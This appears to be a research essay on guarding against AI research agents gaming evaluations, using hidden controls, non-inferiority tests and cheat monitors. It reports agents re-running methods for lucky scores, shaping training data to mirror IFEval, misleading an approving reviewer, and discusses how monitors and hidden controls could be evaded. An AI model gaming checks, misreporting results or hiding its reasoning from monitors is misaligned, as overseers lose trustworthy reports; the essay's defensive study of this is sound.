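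Bertran and colleagues then replaced the scores with a simplified Ladder that reported only whether each model beat the best so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. On the five classification datasets, with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, they could guarantee the accuracy of every improved model to within about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. So a harness can withhold a good deal of information without hindering honest work, at least on tasks like these.

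These agents had labelled training data, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents had no correct labels and could learn them only through the server. Their instructions were also mild: try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance "at all costs", 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10 per cent better on that data than on separate data. An agent in training for a reward is probably somewhere between these two conditions.

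Bertran and colleagues also detected overfitting by condensing each model's recipe into a prompt of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and asking a new agent to rebuild the model without the validation data. The rebuilt model fell clearly short in all 38 overfitted cases, and in 6 of the other 64. A developer could run the same test on a pipeline that passed its control. This would probably expose inferred labels and lucky seeds, which a short description can't convey. It would miss a shortcut such as counting the most common answer, because that fits in one sentence.

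### How often to run a control

A harness can avoid leaking control labels by making a new control for every run. This is easy for the probe study, since a program can insert the nonsense word into a new random half of the texts each time. The labels an agent inferred from the last run are then useless, but the agent can still pass by luck.

Suppose a control is so noisy that a broken pipeline passes it 20 per cent of the time. A pass mark of 55 per cent on 100 texts would give roughly this rate. By the earlier formula for retries, a broken pipeline then has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs. The table shows how quickly a reported pass loses its value if the agent reports only its best run. It assumes that half of all pipelines are sound and that a sound one passes each run 95 per cent of the time.

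| Runs allowed | Broken pipelines with at least one pass | Share of passing pipelines that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

With ten runs, a pass says almost nothing, because 50 per cent of the pipelines were sound to begin with.

The same ten runs are strong evidence if the harness counts all of them. A broken pipeline will pass about two, and a sound one will pass nine or ten. If a pipeline must pass at least eight, a sound one succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a broken one less than once in 10,000. The harness should therefore record and report every run of the final control, including failures.

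If a single pass is enough, the developer has to limit the number of runs, k. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 5 per cent, k × p must be less than 0.05, where p is the chance of a lucky pass on one run. With the 60 per cent pass mark from the earlier example, a control on 200 texts allows about 17 runs, but on 50 texts even one run is too many.

These limits apply to the final test, not to practice controls. But an agent could treat the final runs as practice by changing one seed and calling the result a new version. The developer can prevent this by fixing the number of final runs in advance. If the agent submits another version, the earlier final runs stay in the report and count towards the limit.

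Telling an agent about the final test may not change how it uses its submissions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that it had to make 20 submissions. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds. This is a single anecdote, and the required number of submissions may have encouraged the repetition.

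The harness can also choose which results are scored, instead of leaving that choice to the agent. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial research, selects them by a fixed rule that uses only data from the training period. In the probe study, the harness could draw the final seeds itself and average the scores, so the agent would gain nothing from finding a lucky seed.

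## A pass/fail capability check and the losses it let through

In the weak-to-strong study, agents could work out a hidden label by changing one prediction and watching the score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) prevented this by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate program tested the model and returned only overall scores.

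The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is processing). Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and looked at the scores.

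A model can do well on safety tests by becoming useless, for instance by refusing every request. Each method therefore also had to pass a check that the model's general ability had not fallen. This capability check is an outcome-neutral criterion, because the researchers fixed the rule in advance and a pass doesn't depend on how much the misbehaviour fell. They did not train the agents to pass it, but a method that failed could not win, so the study shows what happens to such a check when agents search hard for a high score.

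### The defences

Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline was the original model's score. The agent's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed on each benchmark. This is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, which made it hard to score well by overfitting one benchmark. When the researchers scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

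The researchers also held out one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour. The data for these benchmarks belonged to a separate user account, and only the evaluator could read it.

Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, data and settings. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The evaluator scored only approved code, and any edit required new approval.

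The frozen paper works like a small Registered Report, but it does little to limit selection. The agents made between 44 and 221 attempts on each kind of misbehaviour, and they wrote a new paper for each attempt after seeing the scores of the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high.

The safety gains still look real. The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases.

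The defences protected the capability check less well. The researchers drew its questions from public test sets and used the same sample every time. The agents could search the web, so the main obstacle to finding those questions and training on them was the monitor that read their code. The researchers also had no held-out capability benchmark to show whether a method had preserved ability in general or only on the three tests the agents knew about.

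### How far ability could fall

The check used 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 200 school math problems from GSM8K. It also used 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing a minimum number of words.

On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the original model's accuracy and another for the trained model's. A method failed only if the trained model's interval lay wholly below the original's. With accuracy *a* on *n* questions, each interval extends on either side by about

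h = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For a model that gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right, h is about 6.4 percentage points, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 13 points apart. A model could drop from 140 correct answers before training to 114 afterwards and still pass. Chen and colleagues put the allowance at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

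Requiring the intervals not to overlap makes a loss harder to detect than it would be with an ordinary significance test. With the same 200 questions, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would flag a drop of about 8 points.

The rule also becomes more lenient as the evidence gets weaker. With only 50 questions, each interval would extend almost 13 points on either side, and a 25-point drop could pass. A research agent that could choose the number of questions would have a better chance of passing if it chose a small number.

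### What got through

Accuracy on IFEval fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination). Accuracy on MMLU stayed level or rose in eight cases, and accuracy on GSM8K did so in seven. But GSM8K accuracy fell by 10 points under the winning method for reward hacking and by 5 points under the winning method for social bias.

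Noise is an unlikely explanation for the IFEval results. If training had no real effect on the score, ten independent comparisons would all show a drop about one time in a thousand. These ten were not fully independent, because they involved only five original models. But each of the five largest drops would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test, because with 200 questions per model a drop of 8.2 points is enough at any accuracy. The true losses may even be slightly larger than the measured ones, because only methods that passed the capability check could win, and luck on its questions helps a method pass.

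These losses show that a method could pass the check while reducing a model's general ability. Ordinary side effects of training could explain them all, so they aren't evidence that the agents meant to exploit the check. The agent's paper on the winning deception method describes one such side effect. A model trained to ignore pressure added to a question may learn to ignore anything added to the question, including a legitimate request about the format of the answer. The agents also made some effort to avoid such damage, as 63 per cent of all their methods included a component meant to preserve general ability.

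A search can use up the loss of ability that a pass/fail check allows, even if no agent intends it to. Suppose one method closes 60 per cent of the safety gap with no loss of ability, and another closes 70 per cent but lowers the IFEval score by 10 points. If both pass the check, the search selects the second because it closes more of the gap.

Anthropic's shorter account of the study says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the IFEval results. The claim rests on treating a failure to detect a loss as evidence that there was none, a mistake that reviewers of Registered Reports are told to look out for. The account warns that the methods may have harmed unmeasured abilities, but that warning doesn't cover IFEval, which the study did measure.

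### Requiring evidence against a serious loss

A non-inferiority test, as in the drug trials described earlier, would reverse the burden of proof. A method would pass only if the data ruled out a loss as large as a chosen margin, δ, so having few questions would make passing harder rather than easier.

If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2a(1 − a) / δ²

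The 1.645 gives a method that really loses δ at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a method that loses nothing an 80 per cent chance of passing (the test's power). For an accuracy of 70 per cent and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,040.

The table shows how often methods with different true losses would pass, under the same assumptions.

| True loss | Study's rule, 200 questions | Non-inferiority, 200 questions | Non-inferiority, 1,040 questions |
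|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 29% | 80% |
| 5 points | 96% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 points | 75% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 15 points | 36% | under 1% | under 1% |

The study's rule would let through three-quarters of methods that reduce capability by 10 points. A developer who switched to a non-inferiority test would need more than 200 questions, because with only 200 the test would reject about seven in ten methods that don't reduce it.

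A paired comparison needs fewer questions. The calculation above allows for the chance that one model gets an easier set of questions than the other, but in the study both models answered the same ones. A developer can therefore compare the answers question by question, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores.

If training changes the result on a share *d* of the questions, equally often in each direction, the number needed is about

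n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ²

With a 5-point margin, this gives about 495 questions if a fifth of the results change and about 250 if a tenth do. If the two models' answers were unrelated, 42 per cent would differ and the number of questions would again be 1,040.

Chen and colleagues kept the check small because it ran on every submitted method and had to finish within minutes. A developer could keep the quick check during the search and apply the larger test only to the leading methods. The larger test should use new questions, because the leading methods may rank highly partly because of luck on the old ones. New questions would be easy to find for MMLU, at least, since its test set has 14,042.

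The choice of rule matters even more for a faint positive control. In the invented probe study, suppose a careful pipeline detects a faint planted signal in 60 per cent of 200 texts, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The developer copies Anthropic's rule and rejects an agent's pipeline only if its confidence interval lies entirely below the careful pipeline's. A pipeline with scrambled labels scores 50 per cent, and its interval reaches about 57. The careful pipeline's interval starts at about 53, so the two overlap and the broken pipeline passes.

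### Winners at the edge of the limit

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Another language model tested each submission in 548 conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

An extra check tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A language model rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and a submission failed only if its confidence interval lay entirely above the original model's.

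For the 32-billion-parameter model, that limit was 1.024, and the winning submission's interval began at 1.024. For the larger model, the limit was 1.005, and the winner's interval began at 1.004. This can happen without anyone aiming for the limit, because a search for the highest score under a limit tends to end there.

The over-refusal check also prevented much worse outcomes. It accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring rejected submission had a safety score of 48.02, compared with 21.61 for the winner, and every submission that scored between them also failed the over-refusal check.

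The over-refusal check allowed only a small loss in absolute terms. The winner's average over-refusal rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the original model. Almost all the conversations received the lowest rating, so the intervals were very narrow. The IFEval check used the same rule, but its intervals were much wider, so it allowed a much larger loss.

### The 39 flagged methods

After each run, the researchers checked the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. A monitor split each record into sections and rated each section from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat). It flagged any record with a section rated 4 or above, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged record in full to confirm.

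This process caught 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a better score. In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some methods fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its kind of misbehaviour, and none became a winner.

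One agent that re-ran a method described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The re-run was a form of retrying, like choosing lucky seeds in the weak-to-strong study.

One of the format-copying cases concerned the capability check. The agent planned to add training examples with format constraints and to stress in its description that these were "genuinely generic" and not "mirrors of ifeval's specific taxonomy". The agent earned no points from IFEval, so it probably added the examples to keep the method from failing the check. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the whole record, confirmed the case as cheating. The quotation alone doesn't prove that the data copied IFEval, since an agent with generic data might write the same thing.

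Such training would be a form of special-casing. A model could practise the kinds of instruction in IFEval and keep its score while getting worse at following other instructions.

This is hard to distinguish from honest work. The winning deception method also trained the model on format instructions that a program can verify, and its paper cites IFEval as the source of the idea. The paper states that the method does not imitate any benchmark item, and the audit did not count it as cheating. Practising format instructions is a sensible way to preserve the ability to follow them, but it also makes IFEval a weaker test of that ability because the training data now resembles the test. Deception was still among the five cases with the largest falls on IFEval, so the model's ability to follow other kinds of instruction may have fallen further. The developer could check this with a hidden test of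 a different type, such as one that requires the model to carry out several steps in a given order.

### What the monitor can miss

The 39 cases are a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed only the records that the monitor had already flagged, and the rest were not checked again. Chen and colleagues also report no test of the monitor on planted cheats, which would have been its positive control. If the monitor catches half of all cheating, the true number is about 78.

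The monitor's success depends on the agents writing down what they are doing. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent trained on a reward for passing could learn to leave its reasoning about cheating out, especially if the training also penalised flagged records.

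A monitor that reads a long record in sections may also miss a cheat made up of several steps that each look harmless. The monitor here combined summaries of the sections, which should help, but a summary can leave out the detail that connects the steps.

The agents and their reviewers may share blind spots too, since Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that models with shared weights and training may make similar errors. It also expects optimisation to favour the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. More human reading would be of limited help, because *automated alignment runs are hard to study* found that researchers who looked through the logs of such projects often formed wrong impressions.

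A check after the run also comes too late to stop a cheat from spreading. The agents shared their results and code as they worked, so others could build on a flagged method before anyone removed it. For example, one agent's copied training data could end up in another agent's method, although the monitor that approved code could still reject it there.

Finally, the monitor checks for broken rules, and a method can lower a model's IFEval score by 12 points without breaking any. The loss appears only in the capability scores, and the pass/fail rule had already accepted it.

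## Hidden controls in physics, drug testing and crowd work

The agents in Anthropic's study knew which benchmarks made up the capability check, and one of them apparently planned its training data with IFEval in mind. Hidden controls are supposed to prevent this, because an agent can't prepare for a check it can't tell apart from ordinary work. Held-out unit tests have a similar purpose in coding. Physicists, drug-testing programmes and companies that employ online workers have gone further by mixing controls into the work.

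### A fake discovery at LIGO

LIGO uses two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, to search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that colliding black holes give off. A passing wave very slightly changes the distances between mirrors four kilometres apart, and a laser measures the change. When LIGO and its European partner Virgo searched for waves in 2009 and 2010, nobody had detected one directly.

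LIGO's website describes a blind test that the data analysts agreed to in advance. A few members of the two collaborations could secretly add one or more fake signals, or none, and would keep the details in an envelope until the search was complete. The blog post *Certainty is a contact sport* quotes the journalist Nicola Twilley's account, in which everyone knew who the four people in the group were but, as LIGO's spokeswoman put it, "we didn't know what, when, or whether".

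On 16 September 2010, the injection team moved the mirrors in all the detectors together, in the pattern a real wave would produce. The scientists on duty noticed the signal within a minute or so. They knew it might be fake but alerted partner telescopes to look for a matching flash of light.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the analysts then worked out whether noise could explain the signal. They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any remaining match had to be an accident. A hundred shifts showed only that noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 23 years. The analysts next tried every possible shift in five-second steps on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data. They found five matches at least as strong, or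 one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched in six categories, they divided the 40,000 years by six, which gave about one in 7,000 years.

The teams also checked seismometers, microphones and weather records, and investigated a loud glitch that occurred in the Louisiana detector nine seconds before the signal. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed it, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

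The analysts put more effort into the fake than into a routine event, and the review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls that effort "extreme". But they couldn't tell the fake from a real wave, so a real wave of the same strength would presumably have received the same effort. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, adds that the uncertainty worked against bias in both directions. It gave scientists who hoped for a Nobel prize a reason to doubt the signal, and those who wanted to dismiss it as a probable fake a reason to keep working.

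*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which one fake signal fell in a period of strong ground movement near the Louisiana detector. A data-quality filter rejected the whole period, including the signal. The organisers revealed the details of the test before the analysts had looked for strong candidates among the rejected data, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would have recovered the signal unaided. It did show that the filter could remove a signal, which adding the fake signal after filtering would not have revealed.

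### Salting the search for dark matter

Physicists who search for dark matter use a similar method called salting. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) defines it as injecting fake signal events into the data while hiding their identity, number and distribution from the analysts. The fake events are removed only after the analysts have settled the details of their analysis.

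The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) looks for dark matter with ten tonnes of liquid xenon. A particle that hits a xenon nucleus should produce a flash of light and free some electrons, which produce a second signal. LZ makes its fake events, called salt, by combining pairs of such signals from calibration runs that it keeps away from the analysts. According to *Latest results from the LUX ZEPLIN Experiment* (Brás, 2025), the team draws the settings for the fake events' energies at random and keeps them hidden. It also limits the number of fakes to what LZ's previous result allows for real dark matter, presumably because a larger number would not be believable.

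In one 220-day LZ run, the team injected eight fake events. Cottle (2025) reports that seven passed all the analysts' filters, about the rate they expected, and that the team did not change its model after removing the fake events. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports no excess of events over the background in the combined data from this run and an earlier one.

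Seven out of eight is a poor measurement of how well the analysis finds signals, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to almost 100 per cent. LZ can measure that more precisely with calibration runs. The salt is there mainly to stop the analysts from adjusting their filters to get the result they want.

Another experiment, CDMSlite, used much more salt. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) explains that the team replaced between 280 and 840 recorded events with artificial ones and hid the exact number. An analyst who saw an awkward cluster of events could not safely design a filter to remove it, because some of the events might be fake and the team would later restore an unknown number of real ones.

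### Why the signal should go in early

All these teams added the fake signal before the analysis they wanted to test. LIGO added its signal at the mirrors, so the signal passed through the laser measurement, recording, filters and search. The older LUX experiment added its salt later, when its software built the event files (*Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies*, 2019), so the salt tested the analysts' filters but not the detector.

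After injection, the same code and the same people handle real and fake events together. There is no separate control file, so an analyst would have to recognise a fake event before they could process it more carefully or with different settings.

The teams therefore tried to remove anything that might reveal which events were fake. LUX gave each fake event a random identifier like those of the real ones and kept the list in a restricted database. CDMSlite changed only the recorded waveform and kept the original event's timestamp and other details. Even so, *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* warns that believable fakes can be hard to make.

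In the invented probe study, the developer could hide the controls by asking about ten properties of the texts and giving the agent only numbered sets of labels. Property 4 might be sarcasm, the real question. Property 7 might be the positive control, a subtle feature that earlier work has already found in the model's activations, such as whether the text is in the past tense. Property 9 might be the negative control, with labels assigned by coin toss. The agent would receive the controls in the same form as the real question, and its pipeline would process all ten properties.

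This protects the controls better than a neutral file name does, but not completely. An agent that reads the texts may notice that the labels for property 7 match the tense of each text, and then handle that property separately by searching for past-tense verbs. Drawing the control properties from a large and varied collection would make this harder.

LIGO's precautions would be too weak for an agent rewarded for passing. Weinstein mentions a data channel that recorded blind injections, and when scientists later asked to look at it, they were told "Go right ahead". The 2010 test relied on analysts who had agreed to be blind and wanted the test to work. The agent would have no such reason to leave the record unread, so it must have no access to the list of controls or the scoring code.

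### Drug-testing laboratories and disguised samples

Commercial laboratories are a closer comparison, because passing tests helps them win and keep contracts. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reports a US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 clinics treating opioid addiction with methadone. The CDC prepared samples with known contents, and the clinics sent them in as if they had come from patients.

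The table shows the range of error rates across the laboratories. A laboratory fails a positive control when it misses a drug that is in the sample, and fails a negative control when it reports a drug that isn't.

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
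| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

For four of the six drugs, at least one laboratory missed every sample containing the drug. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests than with routine ones.

Laboratories appeared much more accurate when they knew they were being tested. In an open test, the laboratory knows that the sample is a test but not which drug it contains. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent among about 350 laboratories in one open testing programme, and 94.9 per cent among 465 in another.

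These figures can't simply be subtracted from the CDC's. The open programmes were voluntary, and only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled, so the careless ones may have stayed away. The CDC's ranges also show the best and worst laboratories for each drug, while the open results are averages. Some laboratories in the CDC study could not detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified, which suggests they lacked ability as well as care.

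A better comparison would send the same laboratories both kinds of sample. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, did this with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. They took drug-free urine, added drugs to some samples at concentrations typical of casual use, and left others blank. The realistic concentrations kept the control from being too easy, and the blanks would expose a laboratory that reported drugs indiscriminately.

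A developer could copy this design to measure how much an agent's pass rate depends on recognising controls. The harness would announce some controls to the agent and disguise others. If the agent passed 98 per cent of the announced controls and 60 per cent of the disguised ones, the developer would know that the first figure was a poor guide to ordinary work. The comparison would be fair only if the two sets were equally difficult.

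Disguising controls is still practical in modern laboratories. The Houston Forensic Science Center began adding mock cases to its analysts' work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre had submitted 973 mock samples by the end of 2018. Of the 901 that analysts completed, they recognised 51 as tests, or about 6 per cent. The true rate may be higher, since an analyst who suspected a test could have kept quiet.

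The centre has a practical advantage because separate staff deal with the police and pass the cases on, so the analysts don't see who prepared a sample. Similarly, an agent wouldn't see which program had built a dataset. But preparing a convincing mock case takes work, because the packaging and paperwork have to look right as well as the evidence.

### Gold questions in crowd work

Companies often pay large numbers of online workers small sums to label data, such as pictures or search results. To check the quality, they mix in hidden controls called "gold" questions, whose answers they already know. A worker who gets too many of these wrong may lose access to the job or not get paid, so workers have a direct financial reason to pass.

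Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who pool information can recognise gold questions. A company has only a limited stock of these questions, so their use leaves patterns that workers can detect together but not alone. The researchers built a system to detect these patterns and tested it on data from a real crowd-work platform. It still worked against various ways of randomising the questions or generating them automatically.

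In their experiments, workers who received these warnings spent more time on the likely gold questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. The result is reassuring, but it probably depends on the workers and the pay. Someone who had to work as fast as possible to earn a living wage might rush any question the system didn't flag.

Research agents can share information much more easily than crowd workers can, as the agents in the weak-to-strong study did on their forum. A developer who runs agents in parallel should therefore assume that they all know what any one of them has learned. Even if the agents never communicate, the model may see thousands of controls during training and learn what distinguishes them from real work.

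### The arithmetic of recognition

Suppose that an agent's pipeline is broken. The agent recognises each control with probability r, and then it passes by special-casing the control. If it doesn't recognise the control, the broken pipeline still passes by luck with probability g. The chance of passing one control is r + (1 − r)g, and the chance of passing k independent controls is

(r + (1 − r)g)^k

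With g = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recognising each control | Passes all 5 controls | Passes all 20 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 37% | 2% |
| 95% | 79% | 40% |

Hidden controls can therefore work even if an agent recognises a fair number of them. An agent that spots half has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all five. At Houston's rate of 6 per cent, it would almost never pass. But if the agent recognises 95 per cent of the controls, five give little protection, and the developer would need 66 to bring the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent.

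Adding controls also makes honest agents more likely to fail at least one. A sound pipeline that passes each control 95 per cent of the time will pass all five only 77 per cent of the time, and all 66 about 3 per cent of the time. The developer would have to allow a few failures or make each control much more reliable.

The formula also assumes that recognising one control doesn't help the agent to recognise the next. This is often false. If every control in the probe study contains the same nonsense word, an agent that notices it once can find all the others. In the extreme case, the agent recognises either all the controls or none, and its chance of passing is

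r + (1 − r)g^k

With r = 0.5, this is about 50 per cent whether there are five controls or a hundred. Varying the controls can matter more than adding more of them. The developer could mix controls based on single words, word order, tense and topic, so that no one giveaway identifies them all.

### Drawing the planted value at random

A developer can also make a lucky pass less likely by mixing in negative controls. If the agent knows that a control always contains an effect, a pipeline that reports an effect every time will pass, so g is 1. That pipeline will fail the negative controls, but with equal numbers of each kind, a random guess is still right half the time.

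Requiring the pipeline to report a number that the harness has drawn at random lowers g further. In the probe study, the harness could choose a share between 10 and 90 per cent uniformly at random, insert the nonsense word into that share of the texts, and require the pipeline to estimate the share to within two percentage points. A guess covers at most four of the 80 points in the range, so it succeeds at most 5 per cent of the time. If the harness always used half the texts, a pipeline that returned 50 would always pass. Requiring estimates of two independently chosen shares would reduce the chance of guessing both to at most 0.25 per cent.

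The harness can also draw the strength of the signal at random, which lowers g for a degraded pipeline that finds only strong signals.

Random values do little against an agent that recognises the control, because it can measure the planted value with special code. At r = 0.95, reducing g from 0.1 to zero lowers the chance of passing five controls only from 79 to 77 per cent. At r = 0, the same change lowers it from a small chance to zero. Random values and disguise are therefore worth using together, but when the agent usually recognises the control, the developer should work on the disguise first.

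### How well models recognise tests

Research on language models gives some idea of what r might be. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations or agent tasks from 61 datasets. Some came from tests and others from real use. The researchers asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test.

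The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on chats.

An AUC alone doesn't determine r, because r also depends on how willing the agent is to mistake real work for a control. If the ratings for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, an agent that accepts a 5 per cent rate of false alarms would recognise about 38 per cent of tests, and one that accepts 20 per cent would recognise about 69 per cent. With g = 0.1, the first agent would have about a 2 per cent chance of passing five independent controls, and the second about 20 per cent.

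These numbers may be too low for current agents, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025 and newer models may well have surpassed it. But the researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a working agent may not consider that question unprompted.

The study also measured something different from recognising a hidden control. Tests in public benchmarks often look artificial throughout, with tidy instructions and made-up names. In salted data, the control and the study share the same instructions, files and format, so the agent may know that controls are present without knowing which they are. LIGO's analysts were in this position. A developer should therefore measure r on its own controls by giving a model the mixed datasets and rewarding it for picking out the planted ones. This would be a positive control for the disguise, although a failure would show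 only that this model couldn't pick them out with the effort it made.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the agent does when it suspects a control. False alarms improve the real work if the agent responds by working more carefully, as the crowd workers did, but they lead to false discoveries if it fakes a positive result. For example, an agent that mistakes the sarcasm question for a positive control might falsely report that the probe succeeded. The developer can catch some of this faking by including negative controls that resemble positive ones.

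### What hiding costs

Planted signals contaminate the data. In the 2010 exercise, all five accidental matches paired the fake signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts removed the eight seconds around the event, they found no matches as strong. The fake had distorted the background estimate they were using to judge it, and a real signal would have done the same.

Salt can also stay in the data after the study it was made for. When LZ's researchers later used the same data to look for a different kind of particle, they had to include events with a wider range of energies. *Search for New Physics via Low-Energy Electron Recoils* (2025) notes that this wider range could still have contained fake events that the first analysis didn't need to remove. The researchers checked and found none, but someone who used the data without knowing about the salt might not have checked.

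Research agents pass results and files to one another, so the harness would need a permanent list of all planted items and a rule for removing them before anyone reuses the data. Otherwise, in the probe study, a later agent might conclude from the shared records that the model represents a property whose labels were assigned at random.

Hidden controls also cast doubt on real discoveries. In September 2015, LIGO detected a genuine gravitational wave. Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, recalls a conference call on which a colleague asked for confirmation that the signal was not a blind injection. Weinstein writes that scientists then checked the injection channel themselves, found nothing, and considered whether a former employee could have planted the signal without leaving a trace.

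LZ faced a similar situation in September 2026, when it announced one event of about 248 kiloelectronvolts that might have come from dark matter (LZ, 2026). Centrum.cz's *Kilometr a půl pod zemí detektor zachytil jediný podivný náraz* reports that this was the event left after the team removed the salt, and that its significance was 2.6 sigma after allowing for the number of models tested, well below the usual standard of five. In SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), the experiment's spokesman says the team is not claiming a discovery. With only one event, a single fake missing from the list would be enough to mislead everyone.

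Secrecy also makes errors in a control harder to catch, because few people can check it. LIGO's injection team used old software with two bugs. One was an outdated model of the wave, which made a collision between a neutron star and a black hole look like one between two black holes. The other was a sign error at one detector, which made the signal seem to come from the wrong part of the sky. The analysts had spent months on the event, and the errors were found within hours of the envelope being opened. An agent that analysed the data correctly would have failed if it had been graded on the type of collision.

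A developer can keep the list of planted items secret without hiding how the controls work. Outsiders could review the program that generates the controls, as long as the random choices for each study remain secret. It also makes sense to tell the agent that controls are present. LIGO's analysts knew about their controls, which gave them a reason to treat every candidate as if it might be real.

The hardest problem to avoid is that an agent can't debug a control it can't see. If the harness reports only that one of five hidden controls failed, the agent has little information for finding the fault. Telling it which dataset failed would help, but would also reveal a control that the agent could then special-case. The practice controls described earlier help with ordinary faults, but not with a fault that appears only in the hidden controls.

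For such cases, the developer could have the harness reveal the failed control in full, withdraw it from use, and let the agent look for the cause. The agent would then have to pass a new hidden control of a different kind, and the report would include the first failure. Each failure uses up a control, so this works best where new ones are easy to make, as they are in the probe study. Revealing the control also lets a person find out whether the fault was in the pipeline or, as at LIGO, in the control.

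## Attention and manipulation checks answered by language models

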